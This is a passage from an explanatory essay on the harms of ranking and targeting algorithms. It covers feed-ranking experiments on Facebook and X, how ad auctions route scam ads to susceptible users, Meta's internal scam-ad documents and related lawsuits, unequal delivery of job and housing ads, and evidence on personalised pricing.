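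Hostile posts also affected people's moods while they scrolled. In short in-feed surveys, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. Sadness changed by around 4 points in the same directions. Neither effect was clear in the survey after the trial, so the changes in mood probably passed quickly.

Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The two experiments also changed feelings by about the same amount, which is puzzling because the one that cut hostile content changed people's exposure to it about four times as much as the one that added it. The added posts may have been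 more noticeable or better matched to their readers' politics, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. This seems to conflict with the idea that engagement ranking favours hostility, but participants saw only posts that X's ranking had already selected. If the ranking selects both hostile and milder posts only when their predicted engagement is high, the two kinds will get similar engagement in the feed. This comparison therefore can't show which kind would get more engagement among all the posts on X.

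### The 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram

The largest of these experiments found no effect on attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, while others kept the ranked one. The trial came from the same partnership with Meta as the deactivation experiments and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

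People used the platforms much less with the chronological feed. According to the researchers' press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time spent by about a fifth.

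It also changed what Facebook users saw. Uncivil posts, which had made up about 3.2% of the feed, fell by 43%, but political posts rose by 15%, and posts from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6%, rose by 69%. Users' positions on issues, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

The same partnership tested two other changes to Facebook's feed. One removed every reshared post, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that neither measurably affected polarisation.

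The feed trial could detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD or more, so a large effect on individual users over those months is very unlikely. A smaller effect could still matter, because affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, which is less than 0.03 SD a year. The trial might therefore miss an effect equal to a full year of that growth.

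Meta also changed the ranked feed during the trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to reduce false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period.

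For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, Guess and colleagues found about 59 in the ranked feed. If the emergency changes cut the ranked figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap between the feeds would have been roughly half as large. This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates don't match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also don't show that attitudes would have changed under Facebook's usual ranking. But the trial compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed altered by the emergency changes, so its findings may not apply to Facebook in an ordinary month.

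### How all four results can be true

| Study | Platform and date | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking switched off for three months | No clear change in attitudes |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Ranked and chronological posts, rated one by one | Ranked posts angrier and more hostile |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranking switched on or off for seven weeks | On: views 0.12 SD further right. Off: no clear change |
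| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down for seven days | About 2 points colder or warmer towards the other party |

The most direct conflict is between the Facebook and X results, and it largely disappears when similar groups are compared. Guess and colleagues removed ranking from the feeds of Facebook users who were used to it and found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X and also found no effect. They found an effect only among people who were new to the ranked feed or had been avoiding it, and the Facebook trial had no such group.

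The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Political posts made up about half of the ranked feed that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X, compared with 13.5% of the average participant's feed on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram. Changing how a platform ranks political posts affects much less of the feed when most of it isn't political. The 2020 trial also took place at the height of a presidential campaign, when many voters had already made up their minds.

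Moving hostile posts down the feed changed feelings towards the other party in one trial on X, while switching the whole feed did not in another. One reason could be that moving hostile posts down removed about 10 posts in every 100 from what people saw, while Facebook's chronological feed removed only one to two uncivil posts in every 100. If the effect were proportional, the 2.11-point gain in warmth would shrink to about 0.3 points on Facebook. With a standard deviation of around 20 points in people's answers, that is 0.015 SD, too small for even the Meta trial to detect.

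Piccardi and colleagues' other experiment fits this explanation less well. In that experiment, two or three extra hostile posts in every 100 cooled feelings by 2.48 points. At that rate, the change in uncivil posts on Facebook should have produced an effect of about 0.07 SD, which Guess and colleagues would probably have detected. Hostile posts on X may provoke stronger reactions than uncivil ones on Facebook, or the extra political and untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed may have cancelled out the benefit. The week-long effect may also fade, or the estimate may be too high.

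Timing matters for the Twitter audit too, because Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about their opponents immediately after each tweet. A reader can feel brief contempt after a tweet and still give her usual answer to a pollster a month later. The four results are therefore compatible. But no one has tested the same change on two platforms at once with the same questions, so how much each difference contributes is still a matter of judgement.

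### When a change of opinion is a harm

These studies measured what people saw, felt and thought, and some of those outcomes are closer to harm than others. The clearest harm is unwanted anger. Readers of Twitter's ranked political posts felt angrier and said they would rather see fewer such posts, so by their own standards the ranking made that part of the feed worse. The harm to each person was small and probably brief. Anger isn't always harmful, since someone angered by a post about contaminated water in her town may be glad she saw it.

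It is harder to say whether the shift to the right on X was a harm. If the trial had instead moved people 0.12 SD to the left, anyone who called one shift a harm and the other an education would be judging the opinions rather than the ranking. As with Tom and his carpentry videos, a critic would have to show deception or some further loss. An invented story about stolen aid that turned a user against Zelensky would count as deception, but accurate reports of corruption in his government would not.

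Gauthier and colleagues did not check whether the posts were true or test what people knew, so their trial shows influence but not whether it was harmful in this sense. The ranked feed replaced many posts from news organisations with posts from activists and entertainers, which is a reason for concern. But on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, chronological ranking slightly reduced news knowledge, by 0.035 SD in one of the estimates that *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* discusses.

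People who feel colder towards the other party are not necessarily harmed by it. Much of any damage falls on others, such as colleagues they stop speaking to or voters whose victory they refuse to accept. Piccardi and colleagues' main results are about warmth and mood, and a 2-point change in warmth is weak evidence about how anyone will behave.

A different objection concerns platform owners' power to influence opinion. If a million people like those in the X trial switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one, about 74,000 more of them would hold a negative view of Zelensky, and elections have been decided by fewer votes. Newspaper owners influence opinion too, but every reader of a paper sees the same front page and can learn its slant, whereas a ranked feed is different for each user. Most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study did not notice when the researchers rearranged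 their feeds. This objection applies whichever way opinions move, and it can be serious even if no single user is worse off.

A system that predicts engagement can favour one political side without anyone intending it, simply because that side's posts get more reactions. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company. The effect on opinion would be the same if a company favoured one side deliberately, but the company would bear more of the blame.

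### What has changed on X since then

All three studies of Twitter and X describe a ranking system that the company has since replaced with the Grok-based one, whose code it published in January 2026. According to PPC Land, the new system drops the old one's hand-designed features. It still ranks posts by predicted engagement, so the general concern remains, but the 0.12 SD shift and the 0.47 SD gap in anger may no longer hold.

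Several later changes affect how often users see posts from strangers, which is central to the explanation for the asymmetry. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X began to favour posts from people who follow each other in July 2026. In the same week, MediaPost's *X* (2026) described the repair of a fault that may have filled feeds with accounts that users did not follow. Users who see fewer strangers in their feeds should follow fewer new accounts from them, although no published trial has tested this.

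In August, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) covered a newer study, which found that X's ranking still gives priority to posts designed to provoke anger, with a greater effect on Democrats. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, by contrast, mainly Republicans and independents changed their opinions. The two findings are compatible, because a post can anger Democrats without changing their opinions.

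X has also written code that could reduce provocation. Mick, who read the releases informally, reports that by early December 2026 X was labelling posts that push people to reply. X says these posts earn no points for the replies they are likely to get, but one of the switches involved is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty is active. He also found a 70% cut for strangers' posts that people repost unusually often relative to how often they like them. X calls this measure "negativity" and had built it but left it switched off.

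## Scam advertising and unequal targeting

Most of the experiments on political feeds changed which posts people saw but not the advertisements. A scam advertisement can harm people more directly than a post can, by taking their money. Ad delivery, the platform's own choice of who sees an ad, can add to that harm even if nobody at the platform intends to target victims.

### How a scam wins the auction for its likeliest victims

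An ad auction multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that the user will act, then adjusts for quality. Suppose a fake investment scheme bids $5 for each person who signs up, and an honest savings app bids $10. Most users have a 1% chance of signing up for either. A few people, perhaps because they are in debt and have clicked on similar offers before, have a 4% chance of signing up for the scheme. If the platform rates the two ads as equal in quality, the result depends on the user:

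| User | Value of the honest ad | Value of the scam ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | $10 × 1% = $0.10 | $5 × 1% = $0.05 | Honest ad |
| Susceptible | $10 × 1% = $0.10 | $5 × 4% = $0.20 | Scam |

Everyone who signs up for this scheme loses money, so a model that estimates only the chance of a sign-up can find likely victims without the scammer describing them or the platform labelling anyone gullible. The same calculation would help a debt charity reach people in debt.

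The scam ad is shown instead of the savings app's ad whenever the predicted chance of a sign-up is above 2%. If a typical user clicks on one such ad out of curiosity and the predicted chance that she will sign up rises from 1% to 3%, she will start to see the scam ad instead.

Personal predictions can increase or reduce the number of scam victims, depending on the bids. In an example with 1,000 users, 50 of them susceptible, personal predictions lead the platform to show the scam only to those 50, and two sign up on average. If the platform instead used the group's average sign-up chance of 1.15% for everyone, it would value the scam at less than 6 cents and the scam would lose every auction, so personalisation accounts for both victims. If the scammer raised the bid to $9, a platform using the average would value the scam at just over 10 cents and show it to all 1,000 people, and 11 or 12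 of them would sign up. With personal predictions, the $9 bid would still reach only the 50 susceptible users, and two would sign up on average.

### Meta's internal documents

The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters began to describe in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the winning articles. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. That is an average of four or five for each of the more than three billion people who use Meta's apps daily. These ads alone brought in about $7 billion a year.

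Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If those estimates were accurate, a group of 100 advertisers each rated 90% likely to be fraudulent would include about 90 fraudsters. The threshold would protect the ten or so honest businesses from wrongful bans, but it would also let the fraudsters keep advertising. Some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes for breaking the rules without losing their accounts.

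Meta made advertisers who looked suspicious but fell below the threshold pay more to win an auction, and called this a penalty bid. Suppose the platform in the invented auction counts only 60% of the scammer's $5 bid. For a user with a 3% chance of signing up, the scam's value falls from 15 cents to 9, and the honest ad wins. For a user with a 4% chance, it falls from 20 cents to 12, and the scam still wins. The more susceptible the user, the larger the penalty needed to stop the scam from winning. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

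Reuters reports that, according to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because Meta's system personalises ads by interest. This is the result expected from the auction example, although Reuters did not report how many more scam ads these users saw.

Stone said the documents gave a "selective view" and the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the true share was lower, because the estimate had included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a new figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The objection to the estimate is reasonable, but even half the estimate would be $8 billion a year. User reports are an imperfect measure because they count only the scams that people recognise and bother to report. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly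 rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users.

### What happened when Meta enforced its rules

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that the volume of scams depends heavily on enforcement. Chinese companies can advertise on Facebook to people abroad, and spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta's staff calculated that 19% of this money came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Reuters links the decision to an intervention by Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

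In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection rather than a hard limit. In another document, staff noted that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, and that this was almost certainly more than any settlement over scam ads would cost.

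Taiwan required Meta to go further and verify the identity of every advertiser. In Meta's own tests in places with such rules, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. But advertisers who could no longer reach people in Taiwan often still had money budgeted for ads that also targeted other countries, so Meta's system spent it there instead. Meta's staff recognised that the harm would move too. A fall in one country therefore overstates the worldwide benefit. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

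Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the checks himself. He bought ads through agencies that resell access to Meta's ad accounts, and used them to ask people if they wanted a 10% weekly return, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. The ads reached over 20,000 users and drew more than three dozen enquiries, and Horwitz told each person who enquired that he was a reporter. Meta's Advantage+ tool, which uses AI to rewrite ads, had suggested adding the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It also offered to test ten versions and spend his money on those that performed best, but he declined.

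### What victims lose

Meta's revenue from scams does not measure what victims lose. A scammer might pay Meta $1,000 for ads and steal nothing, or steal $100,000. The count of 15 billion ads a day doesn't measure losses either, because most people scroll past them.

Americans told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that they lost about $1.9 billion in 2024 to scams that began on social media. The true loss is probably much higher because many victims never report a fraud, but the reported total also includes fake romances and other scams that need no advertising. A British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that the company's platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Both shares can also include scams that reached people through messages or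 free classified listings.

In March 2025, US prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a Chinese stock fraud. Ads on Facebook and Instagram led people to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers persuaded them to buy shares at inflated prices. The ads were an essential step in the fraud, but the case doesn't show how many victims would have avoided it if Meta had chosen who saw the ads without using predictions about individuals.

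None of the published documents shows how much extra money people lose because Meta shows them more scam ads after they click on one. These people may also fall for scams elsewhere, so their extra losses can't be inferred from the extra ads they see. Meta could find out by ignoring personal predictions for a random group of users whenever it ranks ads from suspected scammers, then comparing that group's losses with everyone else's.

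### Regulators and courts since the disclosures

After the first article, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate, and the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026 (Wagner, 2026, *Santa Clara County is suing Meta*). Rhode Island sued on 22 October (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*), becoming the first state to sue Meta on these allegations (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). These suits show that officials take the documents seriously, but their claims are still allegations.

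In a press release of 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said that millions of deceptive ads on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of views in the EU. It preliminarily found that Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it, and suggested remedies that include verifying advertisers. Meta can reply before the Commission decides. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year. A fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be over $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. Meta's staff had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion.

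Victims who sue in American courts have had less success, partly because Section 230 can protect platforms from claims over other people's ads. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, compares two rulings that the same federal judge issued on 24 March 2026, both about ads for Chinese penny-stock frauds:

- In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses the scammers had used argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. The judge held that Section 230 protected Meta, because its tools for spreading ads were neutral and the scammers had supplied the lies.
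- In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors argued that Meta's AI had written some of the false text and generated images. The judge held that Section 230 did not protect the company from that claim at this stage.

The *Bouck* investors lost anyway. In June the judge ruled that if Meta had helped make false statements that led people to buy shares, a federal securities law barred the investors from suing under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

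Courts have allowed some other lawsuits over scam ads to proceed. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued Meta after scammers used his likeness to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. His case survived a Section 230 challenge in 2024, and the two sides have since been exchanging evidence, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads* describes a ruling that users could sue because Meta had promised in its terms to act against harmful content. The *Bouck* judge, however, found no binding promise in Meta's terms.

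Under the reasoning in *Suddeth*, an American platform that shows a scam ad mainly to the people most likely to fall for it has used a neutral tool, as long as it wrote none of the ad. But targeting those people can do more harm than improving the ad's wording. In the hypothetical auction, the scam's text was the same for every user, and only the predictions determined who saw it.

### Who sees job and education ads

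Researchers have measured unequal delivery more precisely for job and education ads than for scams, because they can legally buy pairs of such ads and compare the audiences. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed this method in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought Facebook ads for several kinds of job, all with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

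Small differences in predicted interest can produce gaps this wide because only one ad wins each slot. Suppose an employer bids $1 a click for a job ad, and the model predicts a 1.2% chance that a man will click and a 1% chance that a woman will. Showing the ad is then worth 1.2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 1.1 cents for both, every man sees the job ad and no woman does, although women are nearly as interested.

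Competition between advertisers can cause one group to see an ad less than another, even when the platform's predictions for both groups are equal. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology, and more men than women saw it, though women who saw it were at least as likely to click. They attributed the gap to price, because other advertisers pay more to reach young women and low bids for job ads lose to theirs. Making the predictions fairer would not close a gap caused by price.

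The 2019 job ads may have reached fewer women partly because fewer women than men had the experience for some of the jobs. Later audits compared ads for more similar opportunities. In one, researchers advertised driving jobs at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook showed the Instacart ad to an audience with a larger share of women, though the two jobs require similar qualifications. In another audit, Facebook's audience for ads promoting for-profit colleges had a larger share of Black users than its audience for ads promoting comparable public universities. These audits measured who saw each ad, but not how many people missed a job or a college place as a result.

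### Meta's correction for housing ads

In 2022, Meta settled a US Justice Department case over discrimination in housing ads by agreeing to change its delivery system. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the result. The settlement compares each group's share of the views an ad receives with the group's share of all ad views among the people the advertiser targeted. The size of the mismatch, which the settlement calls variance, is

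variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |expected share − actual share|

If women should receive 50% of the views but receive only 30%, and men receive the other 70%, the variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 20%. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the variance to 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of ads, and by race for 81%. While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to reduce it. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses the wider problem of correcting ad delivery when such data are missing.

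Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with the correction on and off. They used six ads, including two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services, and turned the correction on by declaring an ad to be about housing. They drew balanced audiences from North Carolina's voter records and tested each ad three times for race and three times for sex, for 36 pairs in total. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the correction and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the correction.

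The researchers could not see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads. This made the corrected ads likely to look close to the target. But six very different ads are unlikely to have reached such similar audiences by chance, so the correction does have some effect.

Meta also says that it applies the correction to job and credit ads, though the settlement does not require this. The researchers tested the claim by giving one ad, for a hair product, different labels:

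| Label on the same ad | Share of views that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated target was 42%. One ad is a small sample, but the voluntary correction seems much weaker than the one a court can enforce.

On average, ads with the housing correction reached 9.8% fewer people, and advertisers paid 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, the correction reduced how many people saw it in both of the groups compared, so the audience became more equal partly because fewer people saw the ad. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

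The settlement also counts views instead of people, so showing an ad for a flat to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times would satisfy it. Because every ad counts equally, Meta could meet the race target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. In the researchers' comparison sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, but they recommend that the outside firm reviewing its compliance check for it by comparing the sizes of the ads that meet the limit with those that miss it.

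### Targeting people because they are vulnerable

A company could also deliberately estimate whether somebody is lonely, in debt or addicted to gambling, and then sell access to that person. The system in the scam auction was less deliberate, because it predicted only sign-ups. According to KTVU's *Santa Clara County sues Meta, alleging tech giant profited from scam ads*, the county accuses Meta of this more deliberate kind of targeting. It alleges that Meta uses algorithms to identify vulnerable users, such as people who have clicked on suspicious links, and deliberately shows them more scams.

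Meta's documents partly support this. Its staff knew that people who clicked on scam ads would see more of them, but they attributed this to ordinary personalisation. The published articles describe no score for vulnerability and no instruction to seek out vulnerable people. Whether Meta targeted vulnerable people deliberately affects how much blame it deserves for building the system, but matters less to its duty to fix a problem it knew about.

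Companies' sales material is weaker evidence. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told advertisers it could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it had never used the analysis to target ads and offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. The document is good evidence of what Facebook's staff thought would impress advertisers, but it doesn't show that the predictions were accurate or that any teenager saw an ad because of them. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 audience categories from 19 data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal data) and found that many were inaccurate.

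Researchers could get better evidence by running paired ads. They could recruit consenting people with and without a gambling problem, then buy an ad for a casino and an ad for a cinema, both aimed at the combined list. If the casino ad reached the problem gamblers far more often than the cinema ad did, the system would be disproportionately showing it to the people it was most likely to harm. The test could not show whether the system had inferred an addiction or had only learned from past clicks on casino content, but the gamblers would see the same ads in either case.

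## Prices set from personal data

The personal data that platforms use to target advertisements can also help sellers decide how much to charge each customer. By December 2026, Seattle and several US states had banned setting prices this way. But there is much stronger evidence that companies can do it than that they commonly do.

### Demand, chance and personal data

Surveillance pricing uses data about the individual shopper to set prices, but prices can also vary for other reasons. Dynamic pricing adjusts prices for everyone as supply and demand change. In a random price test, a seller shows different prices to randomly chosen shoppers to learn how price affects sales.

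Customers may not be able to tell these practices apart. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes a customer who returns to an airline's website and finds that the fare has gone up. The airline may have noticed her earlier visit and concluded that she is serious about buying, or the plane may have filled up.

Dynamic pricing can benefit buyers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, cites an estimate by the economist Juan Camilo Castillo that Uber's surge pricing leaves riders at all income levels better off than flat fares would, because it prevents very long waits. A seller that tests prices at random doesn't single anyone out, but it can learn which kinds of customer will tolerate a high price, so the test can be a first step towards surveillance pricing. Insurers and lenders also charge people different prices, but largely because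 some customers are riskier to serve.

### Who gains in a market with two buyers

Personal prices can hurt buyers or bring new ones into a market, depending on what the seller would otherwise have charged. In a hypothetical example, two markets each have one seller, two buyers and a product that costs $2 to make. Each seller knows the most that each of its buyers would pay.

| | Buyers would pay $10 and $7 | Buyers would pay $10 and $5 |
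|---|---|---|
| Profit if the price is $10 | $8 (one sale) | $8 (one sale) |
| Profit if the price is low enough for both | $10 (two sales at $7) | $6 (two sales at $5) |
| Best single price | $7 | $10 |
| Buyers' total gain at that price | $3 | $0 |
| Profit with personal prices | $13 | $11 |
| Buyers' total gain with personal prices | $0 | $0 |

In the first market, the buyer who would pay $10 gets the product for $7 and so gains $3. With personal prices, the seller charges her $10 and gains that $3 instead, without making any additional sales.

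In the second market, the seller's best single price is $10, so the buyer who would pay only $5 goes without. With personal pricing, the seller can offer him the product for $5. It costs $2 to make, so the sale creates $3 of value, all of which goes to the seller. A seller who was less sure of the buyer's limit might charge $4 to avoid losing the sale, which would leave the buyer $1 better off. CCIA argues that real stores often charge less than a buyer's limit in this way because their data is imperfect.

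Rivals also limit what a seller can charge, though not always enough to protect buyers. *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) cites research finding that buyers can do worse when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can. After reviewing the limited research, the US agency concludes that personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some buyers at the expense of others, and becomes less likely to help buyers as it grows more sophisticated.

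### The Instacart test

The best-known recent test of online prices involved Instacart, an American company that delivers groceries from supermarkets. In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, together with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, recruited 437 shoppers for tests in four cities. In each test, shoppers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their Instacart baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers analysed the 193 submissions that were complete and correct.

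Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps reached 23%. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Some differences cancelled out across a basket, so the totals differed by only about 7%.

The researchers used that 7% to estimate an annual cost of about $1,200. According to Instacart's website, grocery spending was $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for a household of four. Seven per cent of that is $1,220, which they rounded down.

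The published totals suggest that 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. The $1,200 is therefore the difference over a year between a household that always saw the highest prices and one that always saw the lowest. The report describes it as extra spending, and newspapers could easily mistake it for what the tests cost an average family. At the Target store in North Canton, Ohio, 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, and the average basket cost only about 2% more than the cheapest, or around $340 a year on the same budget.

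Even $340 might overstate the loss. If Instacart had stopped testing and charged everyone the average of the tested prices, shoppers as a group would have paid the same total. A household's loss would then depend on whether it stayed in an expensive group or moved between groups. The researchers saw each shopper's prices only once, so they couldn't tell which happened.

Instacart replied that it had assigned shoppers to prices at random and had used no personal or demographic data. The results are consistent with this. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, sex, income or past use of Instacart, although they did not have shopping histories for the Safeway tests. Fourteen people in one room saw the same pattern of unequal prices as people across the country. The test therefore shows unequal prices but provides no evidence of surveillance pricing, although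 a sample of 193 could miss a small effect of personal data.

Shoppers still had reasons to object. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." Some shoppers also saw misleading discounts. At one Safeway, everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but Instacart showed different shoppers "original" prices from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked larger to some than to others. Instacart also said that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to choose which shoppers to offer discounts, which can amount to surveillance pricing.

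Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores.

### Personal prices in a field experiment

Much better evidence of how personal pricing works comes from ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022) describes two experiments that Dubé and Misra ran there in 2015.

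The first was a random price test, in which small firms signing up for the first time saw one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399. At the usual price of $99, 24% subscribed, compared with 11% at $399. The economists then trained a model on data from 7,866 firms to predict how each would respond to any price. The model used details the firms had entered themselves, such as their state, the kind of job and the benefits on offer.

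With these predictions, the economists could compare the most profitable single price with personal prices. Serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so its revenue was nearly all profit. A buyer's gain is the value of the service to the buyer minus the price, as in the two-buyer markets. The figures are averages across all the firms, including those that would not subscribe:

| Pricing | Monthly price | Revenue per firm | Buyers' gain per firm |
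|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Uncapped personal prices would raise profit by 19% and cut buyers' total gain by 25%. Although 63% of the firms would pay less than $327, the losses would fall on the minority willing to pay most. Firms in that minority tended to be larger, with about 20 employees compared with 10 for the others. A $499 cap would remove nearly all of the buyers' loss and still leave ZipRecruiter with 8% more profit than the best single price.

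The second experiment tested the predictions on 5,315 new firms. ZipRecruiter charged some of them $99, some $249 and the rest a personal price of up to $499. Personal prices brought in $41.59 per firm, close to the predicted $41.05, while the $249 price brought in $37.79. Their advantage over the $249 price was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.069).

The finding that most buyers gain depends on comparing personal prices with a standard price of $327. ZipRecruiter never adopted that price and raised its standard price to $249 instead. The median personal price in the first experiment was $277, so more than half of the firms would have paid more under personal pricing than at $249. Every firm would have paid more than the original $99. Dubé and Misra chose $327 because a company that understood its market would eventually charge it. That is reasonable, but a customer deciding whether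 to support a ban may care more about the price the company actually charges.

*Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published by Microeconomic Insights, found a similar split between winners and losers in ride-hailing. In its simulation, personal prices raised the platform's profit by about 8% and cut riders' total gain by 2–3%, but left 62.5% of riders better off. The riders who lost were those willing to pay more for a shorter wait.

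Both studies show that personal pricing can work and can have mixed effects on buyers, but neither shows how often companies use it. ZipRecruiter's buyers were businesses that knowingly supplied the data, unlike a shopper whose location history is collected from her phone.

### What companies can do and what they have done

The FTC's research mainly examined what pricing services can do with personal data. In 2024, the agency ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to explain the pricing services they sold to other businesses. According to Groundwork Collaborative's summary, the FTC's initial findings in 2025 were that such companies could use detailed personal data to set different prices. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* notes that the staff warned of possible discrimination and called for more research. Two commissioners,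 including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, opposed releasing the findings.

AI shopping assistants could give sellers a new source of data. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) wrote profiles of six imaginary buyers, which implied spending limits between $50 and $500 without mentioning any amount. A language model shopped for headphones on each buyer's behalf by talking to a seller's model. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most that the buyer would pay. When the intended limit rose by $100, the estimate rose by about $100 on average.

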